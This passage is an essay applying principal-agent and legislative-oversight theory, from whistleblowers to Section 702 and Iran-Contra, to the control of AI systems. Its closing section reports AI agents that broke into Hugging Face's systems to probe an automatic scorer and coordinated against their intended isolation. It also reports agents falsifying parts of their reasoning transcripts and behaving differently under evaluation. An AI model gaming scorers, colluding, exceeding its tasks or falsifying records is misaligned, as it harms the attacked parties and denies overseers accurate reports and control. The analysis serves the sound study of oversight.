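Scholars had long accused the US Congress of neglecting oversight, because its members seldom inspected agencies systematically. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) replied that Congress had sensibly chosen to rely less on routine inspection, which they called "police patrols", than on "fire alarms". Congress sets up fire alarms by writing rules that let citizens and interest groups find out what an agency is doing, object to it, and take their case to the agency, the courts or Congress itself.

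A legislator who searches for violations herself spends much of her time on decisions that harm nobody she represents, and voters give her little credit for it. She also misses most violations, because she can look at only a small sample. When a constituent complains, somebody else has already done the work of finding the problem, and she can claim credit for fixing it. Complaints also help her decide what a vaguely worded law should mean in practice.

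Congress may do more of its own checking than either side in this debate thought. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had recognised.

Fire-alarm oversight works only if people notice the harm, are free to speak, and can reach someone with the power to act. These conditions often fail even where nothing is secret. Seifter (2018) found that American state agencies are generally less transparent than federal ones, and that watchdog groups and reporters follow them less closely. In Krishnamurthy's (2023) survey experiments, residents were more willing to help hold the police to account, for instance by reporting complaints, when the oversight body had strong powers to punish. So people may stay silent because they expect a complaint to achieve nothing.

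### When to believe an alarm

People who complain have interests of their own, so a legislator who doesn't understand the policy needs a reason to believe them. She may have one if they share her interests, have spent money or effort to act, face a penalty for lying, or know that someone may check what they say. In *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) showed how penalties and checking work together.

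In their model, an informant tells her that a proposal is better or worse for her than the existing policy. With probability *v*, someone else then reveals the truth. If this exposes a lie, the informant pays a penalty *t*, so the expected penalty for lying is

*t* × *v*

Suppose policies lie on a scale from 0 to 100, and the informant loses $1 for every point between the final policy and the one he wants. If the penalty for lying is $40 and the chance of getting caught is 25%, a lie costs him $10 on average. He cannot gain more than $10 by lying about a proposal within 10 points of the existing policy, so he tells the truth about those. If he says a proposal is better than the existing policy, the legislator can conclude that it isn't slightly harmful, but he might still be lying about one that moves policy 30 points. To deter that lie, she would have to triple either the penalty or the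 chance of catching him.

When an agency or group puts a lot of time or money into an action, such as spending a year on a proposal or a lawsuit, she can infer only that the matter is not trivial. Except in extreme cases, none of the four conditions is necessary or sufficient by itself, but she learns nothing if all four are absent.

Lupia and McCubbins found many American laws that help create these conditions. Agencies must publish proposed rules and invite comments, and environmental laws let a wide range of people challenge decisions in court. Congress's own auditors can check an agency's claims. Rival interest groups check one another, and a group that misleads a legislator may lose access to her. These laws show that Congress has the means to learn from complaints, but they don't show how often it does so.

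Experiments by Boudreau and McCubbins, in *Nothing But the Truth?*, give some support for using rivals. Competition led experts to tell the truth often enough to improve the decisions of people acting as jurors, although game theory had predicted otherwise. Decisions improved more when the experts also faced penalties for lying or the threat of verification.

Penalties for false alarms matter because faults are rare, so false alarms can outnumber true ones. Suppose a legislature oversees 1,000 programmes, of which 50 are faulty. If people raise the alarm about 80% of the faulty programmes and 20% of the good ones, there will be 40 true alarms and 190 false ones.

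| False alarms about good programmes | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm means a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 2%, because of penalties for lying | 40 | 19 | 68% |

Even the less reliable alarms are useful. Legislators who investigated all 230 would find 40 faulty programmes, compared with about 12 if they inspected 230 programmes at random. With the penalties, they would find the same 40 by investigating only 59 alarms.

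### Snowden, Bowen and Bolsin

Sometimes only people who work for the agent can see the problem. Edward Snowden was a contractor at the NSA, Richard Bowen a senior manager in Citigroup's consumer lending business, and Stephen Bolsin an anaesthetist at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, an English hospital.

| | Snowden | Bowen | Bolsin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who else knew | NSA staff, judges, some members of Congress | His manager, underwriters, risk managers | Colleagues in heart surgery |
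| Whom he told | Journalists | Risk managers, then top executives | Hospital managers and colleagues, later a government doctor |
| How long it took | 2 years from the first article to a new law | More than a year from his first warnings to his email to the top | About 4½ years from his first letter to the end of the operations he had questioned |
| What changed | Congress ended bulk collection of phone records | Citigroup said it had revised its loan reviews | A new surgeon took over |
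| What he paid | Criminal charges and exile | Most of his staff and part of his bonus | His career in Britain |

Bolsin arrived at Bristol in 1988 and noticed that heart operations on babies took longer than at his previous hospital, and that more babies died. In August 1990 he wrote to John Roylance, the hospital's top manager. Roylance was a doctor, but he left clinical questions to the senior clinicians. James Wisheart, one of the two surgeons whose results worried Bolsin, later became the hospital's medical director, so a complaint through the normal channel would then have gone to the man it was about.

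Bolsin and a colleague spent several years collecting death rates. The surgeons could reply that their patients were unusually ill and that the numbers were small. In 1994 Bolsin gave his figures to a doctor at the Department of Health, who filed them without studying them and asked the hospital for reassurance. In January 1995 Bolsin and others objected to an operation on 18-month-old Joshua Loveday, but the hospital went ahead and the boy died. Outside experts then reviewed the unit, and a new surgeon arrived that spring.

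A public inquiry chaired by Ian Kennedy reported in 2001 that 30 to 35 more babies had died after open-heart surgery at Bristol between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical unit. All of those deaths came after Bolsin's letter to Roylance. Paul Aylin and colleagues (2004) found that Bristol's death rate for such operations fell from 29% in 1991–95 to 3% in 1999–2002. The national rate fell from 12% to 4%, so Bristol would probably have improved somewhat anyway. Bolsin said he could not find another suitable post in Britain, and he moved to Australia in 1996.

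Bowen also complained first to people whose decisions he was questioning. He supervised the staff who checked mortgages that Citigroup bought from other lenders, and he began sending warnings in the third quarter of 2006. *How FCIC Spurned Its One Chance at Greatness* (Black, 2015) quotes his testimony that a chief risk officer had started changing rejections to approvals. In one group of loans worth more than $300 million, the staff rejected 716 mortgages, but the officer approved 260 of them and Citigroup then bought the group.

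On 3 November 2007 Bowen emailed a warning about mortgage quality to Robert Rubin and three other senior people, including the chief financial officer and the chief auditor. Citigroup had already built up the holdings that nearly ruined it, and it announced their size the next day. Bowen's warning was not directly about those holdings, but he knew early on how bad some of the underlying loans were. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that after he alerted management, his staff went from 220 people to two, his bonus shrank and his performance rating fell. Black, a fierce critic of the commission, adds that one of its lawyers had Bowen cut about a third of his written testimony, including his account of this retaliation.

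Citigroup's directors could have checked Bowen's claim without understanding mortgage securities. He testified that more than 60% of the loans in one large programme in 2006 were defective, meaning they broke Citigroup's own guidelines or lacked documents. The directors could have asked an auditor to check 20 files chosen at random. If Bowen was right, about 12 would have been defective on average, compared with one if the true rate was 5%.

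Snowden gave journalists evidence that readers could check. The first article, on 5 June 2013, was published with a court order that required Verizon, a phone company, to hand over its customers' call records. Readers therefore did not have to take Snowden's word over the official denial that Congress had heard in March. He said he had raised worries with colleagues and supervisors beforehand, but the NSA said it could find only an email in which he asked about legal training material. He had some reason to distrust official channels. Thomas Drake, an NSA official who had helped with an internal inquiry and later spoke to a reporter, faced ten felony charges in 2010. Prosecutors dropped them all in 2011, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

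The disclosure also let affected people challenge the programme in court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was monitoring them. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so the published order gave it the proof it needed to sue. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the bulk collection of phone records, and Congress ended it the next month.

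Snowden's disclosures went well beyond this programme. In 2016 the House intelligence committee said that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with individual privacy and that he had damaged national security, which his supporters disputed. A legislature that learns about its spy agencies from leaks cannot choose which secrets come out. The United States charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, and he took refuge in Russia, which made him a citizen in 2022.

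### Punishing people for true alarms

Lupia and McCubbins's model implies that the risks these men took made their warnings more credible, because few people would give up a career over a complaint they did not believe. But the risk of retaliation also deters other people from giving true warnings, whereas a penalty for lying deters mainly false ones.

If fear of retaliation cut the share of faulty programmes reported in the earlier example from 80% to 30%, while 2% of sound programmes still drew false alarms, the legislature would receive 15 true alarms and 19 false ones. Only 44% of alarms would be true, down from 68%, and 35 faulty programmes would go unreported, up from 10.

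American law sometimes rewards people who raise true alarms. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Sherry Hunt, a quality-control manager in Citigroup's mortgage business, brought such a case in 2011 over defective loans that the government had insured. Citigroup paid $158.3 million to settle it in 2012, and Hunt received about $31 million. Whistleblowers collect only if the case succeeds in court or settles, which discourages invented claims. But the Act applies only to fraud against the government, so it would not have helped Bolsin.

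### What legislators do after an alarm

A warning from outsiders achieves little unless somebody acts on it. In *What Happens After the Alarm?*, Hall and Miler studied a 1997 dispute over an American plan for stricter limits on smog and soot. Industry groups warned Congress of lost jobs and challenged the science, while health and environmental groups defended the plan.

The researchers asked 15 lobbyists how often they had contacted each of the 51 members of the main House committee. They then counted the arguments that each member made for or against the plan in hearings and in letters to the Environmental Protection Agency. Both sides mostly lobbied members who already agreed with them. Industry lobbyists contacted their allies more than three times as often as undecided members and almost six times as often as opponents.

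Lobbyists gave these allies data, analysis and questions to ask at hearings. One lobbyist described "panic calls" from inexperienced staff just before a hearing. Hall and Miler estimated that an environmentally minded subcommittee member would make about one argument for the plan with no lobbying contacts, and almost four with 30 contacts. Campaign contributions had no clear effect. These results suggest that legislators respond to alarms partly because the people who raise them also help with the work.

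That help comes mainly from groups that can afford it. Industry lobbyists made about twice as many contacts as the health and environmental groups on the other side. They contacted nine members at least 30 times each, while their opponents contacted only one member more than 30 times. The study covers one unusually prominent dispute, and it measures what legislators said, not what the agency did. President Clinton approved the stricter limits in June 1997 despite industry's advantage.

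Legislators can also bring complaints to agencies through private letters and calls. Kenneth Lowande's *Who Polices the Administrative State?* uses records of these contacts from 16 federal agencies to examine whether legislators contact agencies more when they disagree with them politically. The change from President Bush to President Obama provided a test, because new officials moved some agencies closer to a given legislator's views and others further away.

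The records covered about 50,000 contacts from 2007 to 2011, according to Lowande's own summary, *Who polices the administrative state?* (LegBranch, 2018). A member had about a 36% chance of contacting a given agency during a two-year Congress, and political disagreement made essentially no difference. Members were more likely to make contact if they sat on the relevant committee or if a programme was performing badly. Narrow district interests also mattered. Lowande contrasts this with research showing that Congress spends more days on public investigations when the president belongs to the other party. He suspects that private contacts are less partisan because they bring no publicity, but he has no direct evidence for this.

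*Legislators as Lobbyists* presents evidence that members' contacts with the US Department of Labor affected its decisions. Brian Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* concludes that congressional oversight in general significantly affects agencies, although Congress is poorly designed to provide it. Lowande's results suggest one weakness in its design. Members attend to problems in their own districts, so a problem that affects every district slightly may get little attention because each member can leave it to the others.

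### Harm that nobody reports

Secrecy prevents most of the people affected from noticing the harm. Millions of Americans had their phone records in the NSA's database, and almost none of them could complain, because they did not know the records were there. Secrecy also makes it harder to believe the people who do raise an alarm. If nobody can verify a claim, *v* is close to zero, and even a severe penalty does little to deter lying.

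Harm that is spread thinly gives each victim little reason to act. Suppose a faulty rule costs ten million households $5 each and earns one firm $50 million. Complaining would take a household more than $5 worth of time, while the firm can afford lobbyists to defend the rule. Thinly spread harm can also be hard to recognise, even when it is terrible for the few people it affects. If 100 babies have operations at a hospital where 29% die, compared with 12% elsewhere, 17 babies die who would have survived at another hospital. Parents whose baby died cannot tell whether theirs was one of those 17 or one of the 12 who would have died anyway.

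Victims of a harm that appears late cannot report it in time to prevent it. Investors in super-senior tranches had received every payment due to them in 2006, so they had no grounds to complain. People inside the banks saw signs of trouble earlier. Black quotes the inquiry's account of Susan Mills, a managing director in a Citigroup unit that bought mortgages for resale. Between 2005 and 2007, she saw the share of borrowers who defaulted within a few months rise from 2% to 5% or 6%. Her unit slowed its purchases but did not warn the desk that created CDOs, which bought more mortgage securities in the spring of 2007.

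A principal can test whether a lack of complaints is evidence that a programme is sound by inspecting some programmes that nobody has complained about. In the example of 1,000 programmes, if people report 80% of faults and raise few false alarms, 100 such inspections would find about one faulty programme. If secrecy or delay leads people to report only 10% of faults, 100 inspections would find four or five, almost as many as if nobody ever complained.

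## Refusal, expiry dates and dismissal

A legislator who learns from an alarm that a programme has gone wrong may not know how to fix it, but she may still be able to stop it. Stopping a programme requires less knowledge than improving it, because a principal only has to know that she would be better off without it, not which of many possible changes would make it better.

The losses at UBS illustrate how little knowledge this can take. At the hypothetical margin used earlier, its super-senior tranches earned $100 million a year, and the bank eventually lost $21.7 billion on them. Let *p* be the chance of such a loss in any one year. With both amounts in billions, refusing the trade was the better choice if

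*p* × 21.7 > (1 − *p*) × 0.1

This holds once *p* exceeds about 0.46%, or 1 in 218. No director could have calculated *p*, but a director could have refused the trade unless somebody gave her good reason to think *p* was below that threshold.

The calculation assumes that a bank that doesn't make the trade is no worse off than before. A patient with a burst appendix can also refuse surgery, but that right protects her less because she may die without it. A principal must also be able to withstand the harm that stopping may cause. In 2009 Judge Walton suspended ordinary access to the phone records but let their collection continue, because he could not rule out that the records were vital. Finally, a principal needs some way to check that the agent has stopped.

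### A bank that left structured products

In 2005 Toronto-Dominion Bank (TD), one of Canada's five largest banks, left much of its business in structured products, investments such as CDOs that banks build out of other assets. Its chief executive, Ed Clark, told a US Senate committee only that TD was "not comfortable with the associated risks" (Clark 2009, *Testimony of W Edmund Clark*), although popular accounts hold that he refused to sell what he did not understand. According to American Banker's *Lifetime Achievement Honoree*, he had decided that few people could follow such a complicated business and that staying in it was too risky. Clark had a Harvard doctorate in economics and used to teach his assistant bond mathematics, so he probably understood these products better than most bank directors. His decision is therefore weak evidence of what an uninformed principal can do.

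He also withdrew from only part of the business. GlobalCapital (2005) reported on an internal memo announcing cuts to "less profitable and more complex activities". TD would sell structured credit products to clients only in Canada but keep trading them worldwide on its own account.

For the third quarter of 2005, TD Bank (2005) reported losses and restructuring charges of C$40 million after tax from the withdrawal. Its fourth-quarter results added another C$74 million, or 10 cents a share, against earnings of $1.06 a share before unusual items. Profit in the division that included this business fell by 66% that quarter, partly because of the withdrawal, according to Investment Executive's *TD earnings drop in fourth quarter*. These figures exclude whatever TD would have earned from the business in 2006 and early 2007, when other banks were still making money from it. Clark took some criticism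 at the time.

Luck explains part of the result, since Clark recognised the danger in one complicated business but missed it in another. In TD Bank's *RBC Capital Markets Canadian Bank CEO Conference* (2009), he said his greatest regret was staying in credit derivative trading when the bank left structured products. TD had bought bonds along with protection against their default, and none of its scenarios included a market in which nobody would bid for assets.

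Canadian conditions also helped. Canadian banks could not lend more than 80% of a home's value without insurance, and they generally kept the mortgages they made. But TD's Canadian competitors operated under the same conditions. Clark told the senators that Canadian banks had written down about C$18 billion since the crisis began, while TD had written down almost nothing. If he was right, the withdrawal probably made some difference, although he was not a neutral witness and he warned against exaggerating Canada's success.

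One bank's experience cannot show that refusing complicated business usually leaves a bank better off. If 20 chief executives had each given up a different business in 2005, people would remember the one who gave up the business that later collapsed. If the crisis had come in 2015, TD would have missed ten years of profits from the business it gave up, and Clark might have looked timid, though his reasons in 2005 would have been just as good.

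### Section 702 and the date that passed

A sunset clause ends a legal power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Opponents of a permanent law need a majority in both houses of Congress to repeal it, and usually the president's signature. With a sunset clause, supporters need a majority to renew it, and legislators who do not know enough to improve a programme can still let it expire by withholding their votes.

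Congress passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, and it has always had an expiry date. It lets the government require American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The government had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Some targets write to Americans, and the FBI can search the collected messages for a particular American without a warrant.

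By the FBI's count, such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. When Congress renewed the power in 2024, it wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures into law. The approaching deadline may have made the FBI more careful, but Congress has to rely on the FBI to count its own searches.

The next deadline was 20 April 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026). Congress moved it to 30 April and then to 12 June because members could not agree on a longer renewal. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year extension with monthly reviews of the FBI's searches, but no warrant requirement. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

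President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies then refused to renew the Section 702 surveillance power, as WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* reported. On 11 June, 19 House Republicans and all but seven House Democrats voted down a short extension, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). Some of those Republicans wanted a warrant requirement. Section 702 lapsed at the end of the next day.

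The government kept collecting communications anyway. The surveillance court approves the programme's rules every year, and had reportedly done so in March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that, under the law, any existing order "shall continue in effect" until it expires. By the usual calculation, the March 2026 order expires on 17 March 2027. Companies that refuse to comply risk fines of $250,000 a day. Nobody has tested this continuation in court since the lapse, but in 2008 the surveillance court upheld a continuation under an earlier law with similar wording.

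Congress let the surveillance power expire. Five months later, in November 2026, Jay Clayton, by then director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

The lapse did change the bargaining. Before June, supporters had warned of grave danger, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that about 65% of the president's daily security briefing depended on the programme. The Brennan Center, which wants tighter rules, accused supporters of using false warnings to push through a renewal without reform. Once the deadline had passed and collection continued, the warnings became much less persuasive. Opponents could then wait for the November elections, in which Democrats won both houses. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House intelligence committee, supports the programme and urged Congress to renew it before the new members arrived. *Intelligence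 Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Himes predicting that the next Congress would pass "a very different 702".

But the continuation clause also weakened Congress's bargaining position in June. The agencies had little reason to concede a warrant requirement when they would lose nothing for nine months. The clause protected the country from a sudden loss of intelligence, which removed most of the pressure a sunset is supposed to create. That pressure should grow as March approaches.

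Much of the bargaining also had little to do with surveillance. Democrats wanted a permanent director to replace Pulte, and Trump nominated Clayton on the day of the House vote. A few days later Trump said he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his election bill. A sunset clause gives bargaining power to anyone who can block renewal, whether or not they want better oversight.

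In September, voters still could not see what the surveillance court had concluded in March, although two senators, one from each party, had asked the government to publish its opinion. Baratta (2026) reported that month in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the legal deadline for publishing it had passed almost two weeks earlier.

By late November some supporters planned to add the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. More than 25 civil society groups objected that this would prevent a proper debate. On 18 November negotiators had not settled whether to include it. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported that the defence bill was in the last stage of negotiation in early December. Adding the renewal would make it much harder to refuse,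 since members could not reject it without also rejecting the defence bill.

| How Congress grants the power | What happens if Congress cannot agree |
|---|---|
| Permanent law | The agency keeps its power |
| Sunset clause | The agency loses its power on the expiry date |
| Sunset clause that lets existing orders run on | The agency loses its power when the last order expires |
| Renewal inside the defence bill | The agency's power still runs out, but the defence bill fails too |

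### The Boland amendments and Iran-Contra

Congress can also stop a programme by refusing to pay for it. In the early 1980s President Reagan's administration supported the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Edward Boland, chairman of the House intelligence committee, sponsored a series of bans on this support. The first, in December 1982, barred the CIA and the Defense Department from spending money for the purpose of overthrowing the Nicaraguan government. Officials replied that their purpose was to stop Nicaragua from arming rebels in El Salvador, and the aid continued.

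In October 1984 Congress prohibited any agency involved in intelligence activities from spending money to directly or indirectly support military operations in Nicaragua. Legislators did not need to understand guerrilla warfare to write the ban, and Representative Edward Boland had told the House plainly that it would end American support for the war.

Officials evaded the ban by using other people and other sources of money. Oliver North, a marine officer on the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, organised weapons deliveries to the contras. Saudi Arabia gave them about $32 million, private donors gave more, and North's network passed on at least $3.8 million of the profits from secret arms sales to Iran. A White House lawyer wrote an opinion that the ban did not apply to the council's staff.

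The accounts of the CIA and the Defense Department could not show money that had never passed through them. After newspapers reported North's activities in 1985, members of Congress asked his superior, Robert McFarlane, whether the council's staff was helping the contras. He assured them in writing that the staff had obeyed the letter and the spirit of the law. In August 1986 North gave members of the House intelligence committee similar assurances in person, and they dropped the matter.

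Legislators had put their question to the people they suspected. A better question would have been who was paying for the contras' weapons, since the rebels were still fighting after supposedly losing their main backer. Finding other donors would not have proved that officials were involved, but investigators could have followed the money from there.

On 5 October 1986 Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a cargo plane carrying weapons to the contras and captured an American crew member. The following month a Lebanese magazine exposed the arms sales to Iran, and the US attorney general announced that some of the profits had gone to the contras. By then Congress had changed its mind and voted the contras $100 million, so North's network had operated for most of the time the ban was in force.

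McFarlane pleaded guilty to withholding information from Congress, and President George H. W. Bush later pardoned him. Courts overturned North's convictions, partly because witnesses might have drawn on testimony he had given Congress under a promise of immunity. An official considering whether to evade a future ban would have had little reason to fear punishment.

Congress should find it easier to check whether collection under Section 702 stops when the court's approval runs out. The government needs help from American companies, whose lawyers have their own reasons to refuse because customers can sue a company that hands over messages without a valid order. The check does not cover spying that needs no help from these companies. In June 2026 the Republican chairmen of two Senate committees asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies identify other ways to collect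 the information and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap left by the expiry.

### Dismissing the person in charge

A principal who cannot judge an official's decisions may still be able to replace the official. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided by 6 votes to 3 on 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held that a president may dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026). The ruling overturned a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, from such dismissal.

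In *Trump v. Cook*, the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to keep the rule that the president may dismiss governors of the Federal Reserve only for cause, meaning a legally sufficient reason. Trump had tried to dismiss one governor, Lisa Cook, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* reported that the Court found he had given her no notice of the charges and no opportunity to answer them. The Court also cited the country's "long tradition of independent central banking". Cook could keep her post during her lawsuit, which the ABA Journal said might take months or years.

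Supporters of easy dismissal argue that it gives voters more control. Americans elect the president but not trade commissioners, so if a commissioner can ignore the president, voters who dislike what she does have nobody to punish at the next election. Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote both majority opinions, held that protecting such officials from dismissal violates the separation of powers.

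Opponents reply that Congress, which voters also elect, gave these agencies their goals. A commissioner who can lose her job at any time has reason to follow the president's wishes instead of the law, so the president may never need to dismiss anyone. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in a dissent that neither the people nor Congress nor the Constitution had given the president this power (quoted in KBRA's *New Supreme Court ruling creates streamlined path for President Trump*).

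The objection is strongest for central banks, because a president facing an election may want lower interest rates than the legislature's goal allows. If fear of dismissal made Rogoff's conservative central banker give output as much weight as the public does, the inflation bias in the earlier example would rise from 0.5% back to 1%.

Turkey is a more extreme example. Its central bank law makes price stability the bank's main goal, but President Erdoğan dismissed three governors between 2019 and 2021, the third two days after the bank raised its interest rate to 19%. The next governor cut rates, and annual inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Energy prices contributed, but euro-area inflation was under 11% that month. Erdoğan had overridden the goal in the law without asking the legislature to change it, though his defenders could say that the public judged his choices when it re-elected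 him in 2023.

Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) found that developing countries that replaced their central bank governors more often tended to have higher inflation. Frequent dismissals may cause inflation, but governments may also dismiss governors because inflation is high.

The reasons the law allows for dismissing an official largely determine whose control the power of dismissal strengthens. The governor of New Zealand's central bank could lose his post for missing the inflation target, so the threat of dismissal pushed him towards the agreed goal. If an official can be dismissed for any reason, the threat pushes her towards whatever the person who can dismiss her wants. Requiring a stated cause and a chance to reply at least lets a judge check the reason without knowing what interest rates should be.

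This solution suits some agencies better than others. Congress told the Federal Trade Commission to prevent "unfair methods of competition", a goal so vague that hardly anyone could prove a commissioner had failed to pursue it. A commissioner who can be dismissed only for cause may therefore answer to nobody in practice, which is a good argument for the ruling in *Slaughter*. Some of the Federal Reserve's work, such as supervising banks, also has no clear numerical target. Jones Day's *SCOTUS except for Federal Reserve Board for-cause removal provisions governing independent agencies* (2026) notes that the *Cook* ruling left open how much executive power the Fed may use while its governors keep their protection from dismissal without cause.

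## What carries over to AI systems and what does not

The threat of dismissal works on a central banker because she has a post, a salary and a reputation to lose. An AI system has none of these, so it is unclear how well the methods used to control human experts will work on it. The company that develops an AI system is its principal and directs it without fully understanding it. The company is also an agent in relation to the public, because it knows far more about its systems than legislators or customers do.

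### What principal-agent theory can say

The AI researcher Paul Christiano warned that influence-seeking AI systems might spread through the economy until people lost control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson objected in 2019 that this fear did not fit what economists had found about agency. In their models, an agent who can hide what he knows or does may earn an "agency rent", which is pay above what it would otherwise take to hire him. The rent costs the principal money but does not ruin her.

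*And the AI would have got away with it too, if* replied to Hanson that agents betray their principals as much as they can get away with. Hanson's conclusion therefore holds only if institutions or rivals can stop AI systems from abusing their position.

Carlier and Davidson (2020) took a middle position in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* They thought models of agency rents could help estimate how much wealth and influence AI systems might gain. But few existing models have an agent more intelligent than the principal, and small changes to the assumptions can overturn the results.

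An AI system's aims are also harder to know than a person's. The legislator in Lupia and McCubbins's model learns from a lobbyist because she can estimate what he would gain by lying. Nobody can make that estimate for an AI system with the same confidence. A principal also cannot tell how closely the system's aims match her own, and in Aghion and Tirole's model that match determines how much she loses by approving proposals without checking them.

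Human agents and AI systems both work from incomplete instructions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), compare the objective that a designer gives an AI system to a contract that does not cover every contingency. Between people, courts and shared customs fill many of the gaps, but an AI system may not be guided by either. People exploit gaps too, as Oliver North's network did with the Boland amendments. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends principal-agent theory to AI systems that delegate to other AI systems. Such delegation can put a person several steps away from the work she is responsible for.

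### When institutions need fewer people

Governments and firms have served people partly because they needed them. A state that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep most of them willing to cooperate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that if AI systems replace human labour and judgement, this pressure will weaken along with explicit controls such as voting. According to the paper, companies and governments could bring this about by following their ordinary incentives, without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile machine.

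Some of the cases above support the mechanism. Justice Department lawyers noticed the NSA's alert list at a meeting, and Bolsin and Bowen objected to what their employers were doing. An organisation that gave such work to AI systems would have fewer people who could notice and object.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that technology will advance unhindered, when it develops within a society that can obstruct it. This is a good objection to a forecast about the whole economy, but a weaker one for a single agency, which could lose its internal critics long before AI had transformed anything else.

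### Rivals, penalties and speed

An incident in July 2026 offers evidence on several differences between human and AI agents. OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, on hacking exercises. Some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack that seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had exercises that turned out to be impossible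 and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

Britain's inflation target is a useful check on the Bank of England partly because a separate statistics office compiles the inflation figure and the Bank cannot alter it. Judging an AI system by its results is a much weaker check if the system can interfere with the scoring.

Weber's rulers gained some control by having rival experts check one another, but rivalry was also missing among the agents in the attack. About 95% were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others. Copies tend to share the same blind spots, so using one to check another helps as little as asking a second surgeon who learned the same mistaken belief. Copying therefore makes control harder, though a principal can reduce the problem by using systems from different developers.

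Human experts can also lose their careers, savings or freedom, while courts can punish only the company behind an AI system. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, citing the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can give the company a reason to retrain or restrict its systems, but it does not deter the systems themselves, so penalties do less to prevent misconduct by AI systems than by human experts. However, a developer can switch off or replace a system without the notice and hearing that Lisa Cook was due.

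Some people refuse to take part in wrongdoing even when refusing ends their careers. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* online singled out one agent that had declined to join the attack, apparently because it judged the plan malicious. AI agents can therefore refuse to go along with others, but hundreds joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

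Speed also makes control harder. Within a few hours of the first message on 8 July, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages, and the attack began on 11 July. The surveillance court renewed the NSA's programme about every 90 days, which would be far too slow here. Much of the control has to be set up in advance, through limits on what a system can reach or automatic monitors that can interrupt it. These safeguards also need testing. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses.

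### Testing and reading the reasoning

Developers can test AI systems far more thoroughly than anyone can test a surgeon or a trader. If a system misbehaves in 1% of a certain kind of situation, 300 trials of that kind have about a 95% chance of exposing the fault, and the result applies to every copy. Rare faults are harder to find. If a system performs a million tasks a day and misbehaves once in 100,000, it will misbehave about ten times a day, but 300 trials have only a 0.3% chance of revealing the fault.

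Trials are also less informative if the system behaves differently during them. Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI, mentioned in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. The NSA's demonstration for the surveillance court had a similar limit, since it covered only the searches officials chose to show.

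Only people who have access to the model can benefit from repeated testing. Wijk and colleagues could not run experiments on the main model in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it and barred even its own researchers from using it.

Investigators can also read much of the reasoning that current systems write out as they work. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included this reasoning, so they could see why agents had joined the attack. Senators had no comparable record of Michael Hayden's or James Clapper's reasoning. Such a record makes AI systems easier to control for as long as it reflects what drives their behaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. The public depended on the company for this information, much as the surveillance court had depended on the NSA.

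The records may be less trustworthy than the CIA cables that the Senate committee's staff relied on. The investigators estimated that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. The cases they found were minor and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out having missed others.

### Reviewers who cannot judge the output

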